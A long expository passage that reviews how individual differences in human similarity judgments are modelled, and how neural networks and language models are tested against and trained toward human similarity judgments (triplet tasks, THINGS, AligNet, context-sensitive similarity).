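The three groups for faces differ mainly in how much each attribute counts. Giving each person a weight for each attribute can describe such differences with far fewer numbers than separate maps. The best-known model of this kind is INDSCAL, which Doug Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published in 1970. Willem Heiser recounts for the Psychometric Society that researchers had usually averaged everyone's judgments and treated the differences as noise. An alternative was to make separate maps for a few typical points of view, but Carroll and Chang objected that it would be very surprising if those maps had no structure in common.

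In INDSCAL, the distance between items i and j for person p is

d_p(i, j) = √( w_p1 (x_i1 − x_j1)² + … + w_pd (x_id − x_jd)² ).

Here x_i1 is item i's position on the first shared dimension, and w_p1 is the weight person p gives that dimension. A weight of 4 doubles the length of an axis, and a weight of 0 means the person ignores it. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of Austria, Sweden and Hungary, but each person now has their own weights, which stay the same from question to question.

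Differences between people also help to identify the axes, which a single map of distances can't do. For example, suppose four items lie at the corners of a square in the shared space, with sides of length 1 that run along the axes. For someone with weights of 4 and 1, the square becomes a rectangle with squared sides of 4 and 1 and equal diagonals. If the axes instead ran along the square's diagonals, the same weights would produce a rhombus with equal sides and squared diagonals of 8 and 2. So if people's maps are all rectangles of different proportions, the axes must run along the sides.

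Once the shared positions are known, the weights are easy to estimate. The difference between two squared distances, D, is then a weighted sum of known numbers, one for each dimension, so fitting five weights to triplet answers is an ordinary logistic regression with five predictors.

In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) applied personal weights to odd-one-out questions about faces. They collected 638,180 answers from 1,645 online workers on 4,921 faces. Their model gives each worker a weight between 0 and 1 for every dimension and multiplies both faces' coordinates by these weights before calculating the faces' similarity.

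For 1,000 triplets with 22 to 25 answers each, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 65.5% of the time. That is the noise ceiling for pooled embeddings, and the models with personal weights reached or exceeded it. When Andrews and colleagues randomly swapped the workers' weights, accuracy on 56 new faces fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. The drop shows that the weights are personal, but it may overstate how much they help, because using someone else's weights could be worse than using none.

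*Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* reports similar evidence for everyday objects rather than faces. In its odd-one-out study of 779 US participants, allowing for individual differences improved predictions of their choices.

The same paper measured these differences reliably in 199 English-speaking participants and found that they were related to age and gender. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* applies the idea to accents. Listeners share a set of features but prioritize them differently, and their first language can affect how they perceive an accent.

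### How 20 answers can be enough to help

Regression alone needs more than a handful of answers. Suppose each answer is 75% predictable and the number multiplying a weight is typically about 1. The standard error of the weight after m answers is then roughly 1/√(0.19m). This is 0.52 after 20 answers, which is too large to be much use if the weight is 1, and falls to 0.09 after 600.

Higashi reduced the number by first learning from other people how weights tend to vary. The model describes each person with four numbers, which a neural network calculates from some of the person's answers, and converts them into eight weights. During training, it sees part of a person's answers and has to predict the rest. Higashi then tested it on people who were not in the training data. These are the results for odd-one-out questions about faces, including those that Andrews and colleagues collected:

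| Faces | People | Own answers used | Accuracy from the crowd | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 504 | 20 | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| 100, still images | 1,219 | 20 | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 100, moving in 3D | 1,053 | 20 | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| 4,921 | 1,283 | 20 | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| 4,921 | 1,283 | about 243 | 60.3% | 63.0% |

The gain from 20 answers ranges from less than one percentage point to six. For the largest set, twelve times as many answers added less than one more point.

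In a harder test, Higashi compared the model with the majority vote of about 23 other people on the same triplets. With about 130 of the person's own answers, the model was right 64.2% of the time and the majority 62.5%.

Higashi describes this as recovering a person's judgment space from 10 to 20 judgments, but "recovering" overstates what so few answers can do. If each odd-one-out answer is 65% predictable, 20 of them carry about six bits, enough at best to tell 64 kinds of people apart. The crowd's answers supply the space and the usual range of variation, and the 20 answers only show roughly where in that range the person belongs.

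If a person's background predicted their weights, even those 20 questions might be unnecessary, but the evidence conflicts. Andrews and colleagues could use workers' weights to distinguish well between nationalities and between regions of ancestry. Using the same collection of answers, Higashi could hardly predict ancestry, age or sex from the four numbers. The results may differ partly because Andrews and colleagues compared only the two largest groups, kept only workers with at least 200 answers, and had a separate weight for every dimension. Four numbers may leave out the differences that their classifier used.

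### Stretching the map in other directions

Some people may combine dimensions in ways that weights can't express. Suppose the items are rectangles and the shared axes are width and height, but one person judges only overall size, meaning width plus height. This person sees a 3 × 1 rectangle and a 1 × 3 rectangle as identical. The widths differ by 2 and the heights by −2, so the squared distance is (2 − 2)² = 0. With personal weights, the squared distance would be 4 times the first weight plus 4 times the second, which is zero only if the person ignores both dimensions.

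A personal metric can handle this because it also includes the product of the differences on each pair of dimensions. Five dimensions give ten such products, in addition to the five weights.

In *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, Jain and colleagues studied items whose positions are given by p known features. They showed that the number of triplet answers needed to learn a metric that depends on only d directions among those features grows like dp, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can improve on this in general, even if the researcher knows that only a few of the features matter.

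The number of answers needed depends on the number of items, n, only through its logarithm. A metric for 1,000 items with five known coordinates therefore takes hardly more answers than one for 30 items. Ordinary ordinal embedding is the special case in which nothing is known about the items. Each item then counts as a separate feature, so the number of features, p, equals n, and the number of answers needed is again dn.

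In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) studied the case where many people share a metric. They used preference questions, such as "Do you prefer i or j?", and assumed that each person has an ideal point on the map and prefers the item closer to it. A preference is then like a triplet answer whose anchor, the ideal point, is unknown.

In five dimensions, the metric has 15 unknowns and each person's ideal point has 5. One person alone would have to supply enough answers for all 20. If 50 people share the same metric, they can divide its 15 unknowns among them, so each person has to supply enough answers for their own ideal point plus a fiftieth of the metric, or 5 + 15/50 = 5.3 unknowns.

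Canal and colleagues tested this on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, described by three coordinates. A shared metric predicted slightly better until there were about 20 answers per person, after which separate metrics did better. In three dimensions, a person's metric and ideal point have nine unknowns, so the switch came at only about two answers per unknown. The separate metrics were surely still inaccurate at that point, but less so than the shared one.

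*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) considers people who answer fewer questions than there are dimensions. Learning the metric from so few answers is difficult because some ideal point will usually explain the answers whatever the metric is. Triplet questions don't have this problem because the anchor is known, so even a single answer gives some information about the metric.

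For similarity between faces, a metric that allows any linear stretching seems to improve little on weights. In Higashi's three triplet collections, using the metric instead of weights changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.3 percentage points. One arrangement task, in which people arranged 100 white faces, was an exception. Weights gave no improvement over the crowd there, while the metric raised the correlation from 0.202 to 0.220.

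### When a person uses a dimension the map lacks

Neither weights nor a metric can add a dimension that is missing from the shared map, and experts may use such a dimension. Mah, Tanaka and Roads (2024), in *The influence of expertise and individual differences on psychological embeddings*, asked people to judge the similarity of the faces of basketball players from four teams. The maps of two experts fitted a grouping by team better than one by facial features, and the reverse was true for 12 fans and 16 novices. Only two experts took part, but a second experiment, with Japanese characters, also found a difference related to expertise. The maps of 24 people who didn't speak Japanese reflected the characters' appearance, while those of 13 native speakers reflected both appearance and meaning.

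A map built from novices' answers would have no axis for teams. Suppose there are 32 players in four teams of eight, and appearance is unrelated to team. An expert picks the anchor's teammate whenever exactly one of the two options is a teammate, which is the case in 36% of the possible questions, and answers the rest by appearance. A perfect map of appearance would then correctly predict half of the expert's answers in that 36% and all of the others, or 82% overall.

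More answers would not raise the map's score above 82%. That score might not cause concern, since it would be good in most triplet studies, but the map does no better than guessing on the questions where team matters. The expert's choices of teammates would also be counted as random errors in the fit, which makes the expert look careless.

Higashi tested for such gaps by letting the position of each face shift from person to person. This didn't improve predictions for new faces, and with 4,921 faces the model overfitted and did five percentage points worse than one with no personal differences. However, the shifts depended on the same four numbers per person, so they could capture only patterns that recur across many people and would have missed a dimension that only one person uses.

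Repeated questions are a better check, as they are for shifts in attention. If the weighted map predicts the person's answers much less reliably than the person repeats them, and its errors keep involving the same pairs of items, the map is probably missing a dimension. The researcher can then add one private dimension, with a free coordinate for each item. For 32 items this adds 31 unknowns, because shifting all the coordinates together doesn't change the distances between items. At 38 answers per unknown, that takes about 1,200 more answers, far fewer than a separate map would take.

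### A budget for one person

The table assumes five dimensions and a shared map that already exists, except in the two rows for a person's own map. Most extrapolated entries use 38 answers per unknown. The entries for a map that beats other people's maps instead scale up the 500 answers from Colón and Rogers in proportion to the number of unknowns.

| Goal | 30 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
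| Improve slightly on the crowd, using what is known about other people's weights | 20 (measured with 56 faces) | 20 (measured with 100 faces) | 20 (measured with 4,921 faces) |
| Estimate personal weights | 190 (extrapolated) | 190 (extrapolated) | 190 (extrapolated) |
| Estimate a personal metric | 570 (extrapolated) | 570 (extrapolated) | 570 (extrapolated) |
| Estimate weights and one private dimension | 1,300 (extrapolated) | 4,000 (extrapolated) | 38,000 (extrapolated) |
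| Fit the person's own map well enough to beat other people's | 500 (measured with 32 images) | 1,700 (extrapolated) | 17,000 (extrapolated) |
| Fit the person's own map accurately | 5,100 (extrapolated) | 18,000 (extrapolated) | 190,000 (extrapolated) |

At three seconds per answer, a person would need about 4 hours to give enough answers for an accurate map of their own similarity space with 30 items, 15 hours with 100, and 158 hours (about four weeks of full-time work) with 1,000.

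The laboratory study by Haghiri and colleagues is the closest measurement to the table's bottom row, and 6,000 answers per person seemed to be enough there. At 38 answers per unknown, three-dimensional maps of the study's 100 images would have needed about 11,000 answers. But the participants were unusually consistent, and at 14 answers per unknown the estimate drops to 4,100. For typical online participants, the figures in the table could just as easily be too low as too high. Choosing the questions well might halve the larger figures, but it would reduce the smallest only slightly.

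At the same rate, a shared map of 1,000 items needs about 190,000 answers, which could be split among 500 people giving 380 each. The THINGS embedding is already such a map for photographs of everyday objects. Estimating a separate weight for each of its 66 dimensions would take one person about 2,500 answers, or two hours, so it makes sense to start with a few numbers per person, as Higashi does.

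With only half an hour and a shared map to build on, a sensible plan would be to use about 200 answers to estimate the weights, 100 for repeats and 300 for testing on new random questions. That would measure the person's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points, precise enough to detect a missing dimension as important as the experts' teams.

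## Testing whether a model judges similarity as people do

A researcher can measure how often a model agrees with people by giving both the same triplet questions and counting the matching answers. This takes far fewer answers than recovering a similarity space for either, but it reveals less.

### Reading vectors or asking in words

A neural network turns each word or picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that it computes layer by layer. A researcher can treat the vectors from one layer as coordinates and compare them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In an anchored question, the model's choice is the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. In an odd-one-out question, the model's choice is the item that is not in the most similar pair.

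Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 language models which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers chose to ask the models rather than read their internal vectors because nobody has a general rule for which part of a model holds its knowledge of meaning. Asking also gives people and models nearly the same test.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. A small model may have useful vectors but fail to follow the instructions. Cosine similarity also gives every direction in the vectors equal weight, whereas a model writing an answer can rely on some directions and ignore others, depending on the wording of the question.

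Even the position of the origin can change which option the model chooses. Suppose the anchor's vector is (10, 0) and the options are (14, 0) and (10, 2). Their cosine similarities to the anchor are 1 and 0.98, so the model chooses (14, 0). If the researcher first subtracts the average of the three vectors from each, the similarities become −0.76 and 0.32, and the model chooses the option that was originally (10, 2).

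### Why testing is cheap

If a model agrees with people on a share p of m random triplets, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/m).

With 1,000 triplets and 60% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 triplets it is about 0.5 points. The formula doesn't include the number of items, n, or the number of dimensions, d, because the agreement rate is a single number, whereas a map has nd coordinates to estimate. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

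Studdiford and colleagues collected 2.7 million answers to map 77 models, about 35,000 for each. They could have measured every model's agreement rate to within about three percentage points with 1,000 answers per model, or 77,000 in total, but an agreement rate can't replace the maps they wanted.

The same 1,000 human answers can be used to score any number of models. Using the same triplets also makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose two models differ on 100 of 1,000 triplets, and one matches the human answer on 65 of those and the other on 35. Their scores differ by three percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. If each model had answered a different set of 1,000 triplets, the standard error would have been about 2.2.

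### When the formula holds

The triplets must be a random sample of the questions the researcher cares about. In *The Three Terms Task*, Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023) collected human answers to 2,555 anchored questions about words, such as whether "lemon" is closer to "squeezer" or "sour". They deliberately included many questions on which 14 older word-vector models disagreed. These made up 55% of the set, so a model's score on it can't be taken as its score on random word triplets.

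The answers must also be independent. If 1,000 answers come from five people whose true rates of agreement with the model typically differ by five points, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.7 points. With 50 such people, it rises only to 1.7. A model's answers to the same question asked three times aren't independent either.

An agreement rate, like held-out accuracy, has to be compared with the chance level and the noise ceiling. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives a ceiling of 67.2% for the THINGS odd-one-out questions, where chance is 33.3%, so a score of 60% covers 79% of the range from chance to the ceiling. On anchored questions, where chance is 50%, the same score would cover only 31% of the range if the ceiling were 82%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the vectors of LLaMA3-70B,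 a large language model, stayed below the ceiling on the THINGS questions.

A score far below chance usually points to a mistake. Borghesani and colleagues report that their 14 word-vector models matched the human majority on between 13% and 80% of triplets, where guessing would give 50%. In their results, 13 of the 14 models put "trolley" closer to "lollipop" than to "railway". They seem to have treated the more distant word as the closer one for most of the models. If so, the model with the lowest score actually matched the majority on up to 87% of the triplets.

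### Matching a majority or one person

At least 17 people answered each word question, and on average 82% of them gave the majority answer. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore agree with a randomly chosen person 82% of the time. Two randomly chosen people would agree about 73% of the time, judging by how much the size of the majority varied across questions.

A model that matches the majority answer on 82% of questions thus predicts it about as well as one typical person does. This is often called human-level performance, but a model could score higher, because the majority answer of 25 people is much more consistent than any one person's answers.

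If the target is one person, the standard error stays the same, but all the answers must come from that person. At three seconds each, 1,000 answers take 50 minutes. The ceiling depends on how consistently the person answers repeated questions.

A model should score higher than the majority answer does, since it could do well just by predicting what most people say. The most informative questions are those on which the person disagrees with the majority. If that happens on 18% of questions, 1,000 answers include 180 disagreements, enough to measure how often the model matches the person on them to within about four percentage points (one standard error). Some of the disagreements will be slips, so even a perfect model of the person would get some wrong.

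### Language models on word triplets

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 small and mid-sized language models on the 2,555 word triplets, which 1,322 people had judged. It left out triplets with tied votes, leaving 2,539, and scored each model against the majority. Some of the models were trained only to predict text, while others were then trained to follow requests (instruction tuning).

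Linhardt and colleagues entered each word separately and recorded vectors throughout the network. The table gives the score at each model's best layer. The number after each model's name is how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | Vectors, before instruction tuning | Vectors, after | Asked in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-450M | 82% | 81% | 0% |
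| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma2-2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 81% | 69% |
| Minitron-4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

A model's size made little difference to how well its vectors matched people's judgments, but a large difference to how well its written answers did. OpenELM-450M scored zero on written answers because none had the required form. Llama-3.2-1B nearly always gave a valid answer but did no better than guessing. Its vectors, however, matched the majority judgment on 80% of the triplets, which a test of written answers alone would have missed.

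Instruction tuning brought the vectors of the Qwen and Minitron models much closer to human judgments. Studdiford and colleagues likewise found that this tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model's map matched the human one. High scores on standard benchmarks were a less reliable guide. GPT-5.4 matched the human map less well than some openly available models with lower scores.

The best layer varied between models. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement rose almost steadily through the first two thirds of the network. In Gemma2-2B, it had two peaks, which instruction tuning flattened considerably.

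Choosing the best layer with the same triplets used to score it makes the score slightly too high. A model with 30 blocks and three sets of vectors per block gives 90 scores, each with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all the layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two points too high. The errors are correlated because all the layers are scored on the same triplets, so the real bias is probably smaller. Still, differences of a point or two between models in the table don't mean much.

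Linhardt and colleagues suggest, from only a few of the models' mistakes, that people sometimes judge similarity by association while the models judge it by type. Most people put "cat" closer to "meow" than to "rat", but the vectors of every model without instruction tuning put it closer to "rat". People paired "dryer" with "lint", whereas the vectors paired it with "dishwasher". The vectors also poorly predicted where people disagree, with a correlation below 0.4 between how clearly a model's vectors favoured one option and how strongly people agreed.

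### Telling a model which similarity to use

People can judge similarity by size or by kind when asked, so a researcher can test whether a model switches between the two in the same way. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, used 46 roughly round objects, of which 25 were manufactured and 21 were fruits or vegetables. Both groups covered a similar range of sizes, so judging by kind would not produce the right answers about size.

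The study compared several ways of steering three language models, or changing their behaviour without retraining them. One method was to state the similarity criterion in the prompt, with or without worked examples. The others changed the model's internal vectors, for example by adding the average difference between its vectors for size questions and for kind questions. Each method produced about 2,500 answers, which the study used both to measure accuracy and to fit a two-dimensional map.

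Prompting gave the most accurate answers for both size and kind, but it did not necessarily make the models' maps more like people's. The table shows the correlation between each model's map and the map from people who judged by the same criterion, after shifting, rotating and rescaling one map to fit the other.

| Model | Kind: no criterion given | Kind: told to use kind | Size: no criterion given | Size: told to use size |
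|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

For two of the three models, asking for size did not bring the map closer to the human size map, and for Qwen it moved the map further away. This may be because people who judge by size don't completely ignore the kind of object. A model that compared only diameters would answer every size question correctly, but its map would be a line that didn't show the difference between a ball and a melon.

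### Ordinal measures of similarity between two spaces

Once a researcher has vectors from two models, or from a model and a human embedding, a computer can generate the triplet answers of both. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI), which is the share of anchored questions that both spaces answer in the same way. To estimate it:

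1. Pick three items at random and make one of them the anchor.
2. In each space, check which of the other two is closer to the anchor.
3. Count a match if the two spaces agree.
4. Repeat, and divide the matches by the number of triplets.

A TSI of 0.8 means the two spaces agree on 80% of triplets. Unrelated spaces score about 0.5, regardless of the number of items or dimensions. Other common measures lack a fixed baseline like this. Centered kernel alignment, for example, could be close to its maximum of 1 for unrelated random data. The TSI also limits the effect of a few bad items. If 20 of 1,000 items move arbitrarily far, at least 94% of the triplets are unaffected because they don't include those items.

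The index is unaffected by similarity transformations, as any comparison of distances must be, and it doesn't measure how much the distances differ. In a variant of an example from Soares and colleagues, four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and the last one moves to 100.5. Every triplet answer stays the same, so the TSI is 1. But the move changes which pair is closer together, from the two items on the left to the two on the right. A companion measure, the Quadruplet Similarity Index, reflects this change because it compares the distances within two separate pairs, and its score here is 1/3.

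To estimate either index to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

triplets or quadruplets. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400, however many items there are. Soares and colleagues sampled 10 million in some experiments, which is easy for a computer but more than twice the number of human answers in the full THINGS collection.

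This guarantee applies only to the items in the test. To generalize to new items of the same kind, the researcher also needs a large random sample of items. Soares and colleagues show that the researcher must then replace the number of triplets in the formula with about a third of the number of items. With 1,854 items, the guarantee allows an error of up to 5.5 points, even if the two spaces are compared on every possible triplet. With 32 items, it allows up to 43 points, which is too large to be useful. The actual error will usually be smaller, but a test on 32 items can't establish much about thousands of others.

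### What agreement leaves open

A model can agree closely with a person's similarity judgments and still lack a dimension the person uses. Suppose a person knows 20 kinds of mushroom, of which 19 are edible and one, the death cap, is deadly. The person's map has two coordinates for appearance and a third for poison, which places the death cap far from the others. The model's map has only the two coordinates for appearance.

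There are 3,420 anchored questions about these mushrooms. The two maps can disagree only when the anchor is edible and the death cap is one of the options, which happens in 342 of them. In those questions, the person always picks the edible option, while the model picks whichever option looks more like the anchor. Suppose that is the death cap half of the time.

| Questions | Number | Agreement |
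|---|---|---|
| Edible anchor, death cap as an option | 342 | 50% |
| All others | 3,078 | 100% |
| Total | 3,420 | 95% |

A test with 1,000 random triplets would measure the 95% agreement to within 0.7 points, and the model would look excellent. Yet anyone who used it to find a substitute for an edible mushroom might be poisoned. If the test included only the 19 edible mushrooms, agreement would be 100%. More random triplets would only make these misleading figures more precise, but 40 questions with the death cap as an option would expose the problem.

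Two spaces can also agree for different reasons. If all the red items in a test are fruits and all the grey ones are tools, judging by colour and judging by kind give much the same answers. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, where they fitted embeddings to odd-one-out choices from people and from an image-recognition network. The human dimensions mostly reflected meaning, while more of the network's dimensions reflected appearance or a mixture of the two.

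The best way to compare two similarity spaces is to ask people questions on which the spaces' predictions differ. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* did this with two spaces for the same concepts. One used only properties that people had listed, and in the other, language models had filled in which properties applied to which concepts. The paper tested 1,424 triplets for which the two spaces predicted different answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. The majority answer among 31 students matched the AI-completed space's prediction on 86.2% of them.

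That figure covers only triplets on which the two spaces disagree, so it is not an agreement rate for ordinary questions. If the spaces gave the same answer to 90% of random triplets, and people favoured the AI-completed space just as strongly on the other 10%, its overall lead would be only about seven percentage points. Finding 1,424 disagreements would then take about 14,000 random triplets.

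## Training models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can also adjust a model so that its vectors agree better with people's similarity judgments. This can take fewer judgments than building a map from scratch, because the model already has a position for every item and the judgments are only needed to correct those positions. The correction can also extend to items that nobody has judged.

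Suppose a vision model represents each picture with two numbers, one for how green it is and one for how much it looks like an animal. As in SPoSE, the similarity of two pictures is the product of their green values plus the product of their animal values.

| Picture | Original vector | Greenness halved, animal coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Leaf | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
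| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Frog | (1.5, 1) | (0.75, 2) |

In the original vectors, the lizard has a similarity of 4 to the leaf and 1 to the dog, so the model picks the dog as the odd one out. People would pick the leaf. Halving one coordinate and doubling the other swaps the two similarities, so the model also picks the leaf. The same change also moves the frog, which was in none of the questions. Its similarity to the leaf falls from 3 to 0.75, and its similarity to the dog rises from 1 to 4.

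Reweighting a model's vectors cannot add information to them. If the vectors for mushrooms carry no information about poison, no reweighting will separate the death cap from the edible species.

### Counting the unknowns in a correction

Real vectors are much longer, often 768 numbers per picture. The usual correction is a linear map, a table that makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the old ones. A square table has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Rotating the new vectors doesn't change any similarities, so the answers can determine only 295,296 independent values. If the map has just 16 new coordinates (a *low-rank* map), the count falls to 12,168.

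The last column assumes about 38 answers per unknown, the rate from the budget for one person. That rate was for anchored questions, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| What the answers must determine | Unknowns | Answers at 38 per unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 49 coordinates for each of 1,854 objects | 90,846 | 3.5 million |
| 49 coordinates for each of 1.28 million pictures | 63 million | 2.4 billion |
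| A full linear map of 768 numbers | 295,296 | 11 million |
| A linear map to 16 coordinates | 12,168 | 460,000 |
| One weight for each of the 768 numbers | 768 | 29,000 |

For the THINGS objects alone, a full linear map applied to a pretrained model's features has more unknowns than an embedding learned from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model therefore reduces the number of judgments needed only if there are many more items or the map is restricted.

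The restriction is usually a penalty, which makes each entry of W count as only a fraction of an unknown. The choice of penalty matters when answers are scarce. Penalizing the size of W pulls every similarity towards zero, which leaves the model guessing. Penalizing the distance between W and a uniform rescaling instead keeps the model's original judgments wherever people's answers give no reason to change them.

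*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) provides some theory for such restricted maps. The earlier guarantees in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* covered a fixed set of items and required more items than features. The newer guarantees treat the items in each question as random draws, so they also cover items from the same source that weren't used to fit the map. They assume a limit on the overall size of the correct map, so they apply even when there are more features than items.

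### Which vision models agreed with people

*Human alignment of neural network representations* compared many vision models with the first THINGS collection. A model's accuracy at naming pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, hardly predicted its agreement with people (r = 0.10). Model size and architecture also made essentially no difference.

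The training data and objective did matter. Models trained to match pictures with captions, and one model trained on a very large labelled collection, generally agreed with people better than models trained on ImageNet. Among models trained without labels, those that learned to tell different pictures apart agreed with people better than those that learned only to recognize two altered versions of the same picture.

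The study then fitted a linear map to each model's vectors. It split the objects into two groups so that no test object was used in the fit. With this map, the models trained on captions or on the very large collection predicted 60% to 61.5% of the answers, against a noise ceiling of 67.2%. VICE scores about 64%, but has no coordinates for pictures outside the triplets.

The same maps improved agreement in two other collections, where people had arranged pictures on a screen. This is good evidence that the correction captures something about similarity that isn't specific to odd-one-out questions. But the caption models all reached about the same level, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind probably won't close the remaining gap.

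Models can also come to agree better with people without training on human similarity judgments. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), models trained to sort pictures into very broad classes matched THINGS similarities better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including many trained on far more data.

### Predicting human dimensions from a network

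A researcher can also predict each human dimension separately instead of correcting similarities. *Human alignment of neural network representations* used a penalized linear regression for each of the 45 dimensions that VICE had found. With 768 numbers per picture and an intercept for each dimension, the regressions have 45 × 769 = 34,605 coefficients.

For most models, the regression explained more than 70% of the variation in the leading dimensions, and less in the minor ones. The resulting embeddings predicted odd-one-out answers about as well as the linear maps did, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 across models. Food and animals were easy to recover, but sports and royalty were hard, especially for models trained only on ImageNet.

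Someone still has to collect enough answers to find the dimensions. After that, a model can estimate any new photograph's position on each dimension without further questions.

### AligNet: from human answers to synthetic ones

A linear map leaves the network itself unchanged. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, went further and retrained whole networks, using a method they call AligNet:

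1. They fitted VICE to the full THINGS collection to estimate how likely people are to make each of the three possible choices in a triplet.
2. They fitted a linear map to the vectors of SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, so that it reproduced these probabilities. The corrected model is the *teacher*.
3. The teacher gave a position to each of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and a computer sorted these into 500 clusters.
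4. The computer drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each possible choice a probability.
5. Other vision models, the *students*, adjusted their parameters to match the teacher's probabilities. A penalty kept them close to where they started.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its choice alone. If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student learns which pair is the most similar and that the second is twice as likely to be chosen as the third. The loss is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The loss is 0.18 if the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and zero if it matches the teacher exactly.

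The 10 million synthetic answers were based on about 4.7 million human ones, or only about two for each human answer. But they drew on nearly 700 times as many photographs as the 1,854 that the human answers covered. Using more than 10 million synthetic triplets brought no further benefit on other tasks.

The correction raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. This may not have required the full collection, since the best models in the 2023 study came close to that score with about 1.5 million answers.

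### Tests at three levels of abstraction

Testing a model trained on THINGS judgments requires a separate set of judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected one, called Levels, from 473 people, with five judgments per triplet. *Coarse* triplets show three pictures from different categories, *fine* triplets show three from the same category, and *boundary* triplets show two from one category and one from another.

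| Level | Models before | Models after | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Scores improved most at the coarse level. On fine triplets the weaker models caught up, but the best score was 62.9% both before and after training. THINGS has very few triplets within a category, so the teacher model had little human data on such distinctions.

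A model can score above the last column without judging similarity better than people do, because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each model against the most common of five people's answers, but each person against the most common of the other four. Suppose that on every question, 60% of people favour one option and 20% choose each of the others. A model that always picks the favourite would score about 77%, and an average person about 49%.

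*Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same data, compared six models before this training. Models trained with captions did best on coarse triplets, while models trained on images alone did best on fine ones, so a single THINGS score can hide which kind of triplet a model is good at.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over questions they find hard, so their response times are a sign of their uncertainty. On coarse triplets, the correlation between people's response times and the models' uncertainty rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 after.

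### Similarity that depends on context

Every AligNet student still has one fixed vector per picture. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets a fourth picture, the context, change the similarities among the other three. For example, given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model with fixed vectors picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a deer, people pick the canoe.

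For a context picture c, the similarity of pictures i and j is

(B_c x_i) · (B_c x_j),

where x_i and x_j are their vectors and B_c is a low-rank map that the model computes from c. With 16 rows, B_c has 12,288 entries. The layer that produces them from the context's 768 numbers needs 768 times as many weights, about 9.4 million, so the flexibility isn't cheap. The training set had about a million trials.

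| Vectors | Unchanged | One learned map | Map that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57% | 60% | 69% |
| ViT | 39% | 46% | 54% |
| ViT after AligNet | 58% | 59% | 67% |

The gains are large, but they probably overstate the effect of context because of how the triplets were made. In the original task, people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each screen into triplets, each made up of the two chosen pictures and one that the person had passed over, which counts as the odd one out. The right answer is therefore the picture least like the central one, which serves as the context. A fixed map could often find it by choosing the picture furthest from the context, but the fixed models in the table weren't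 given the context.

The conversion also assumes that the two chosen pictures are similar to each other, but someone shown a zebra might choose a horse for its shape and a striped shirt for its pattern.

### Similarity in a named respect

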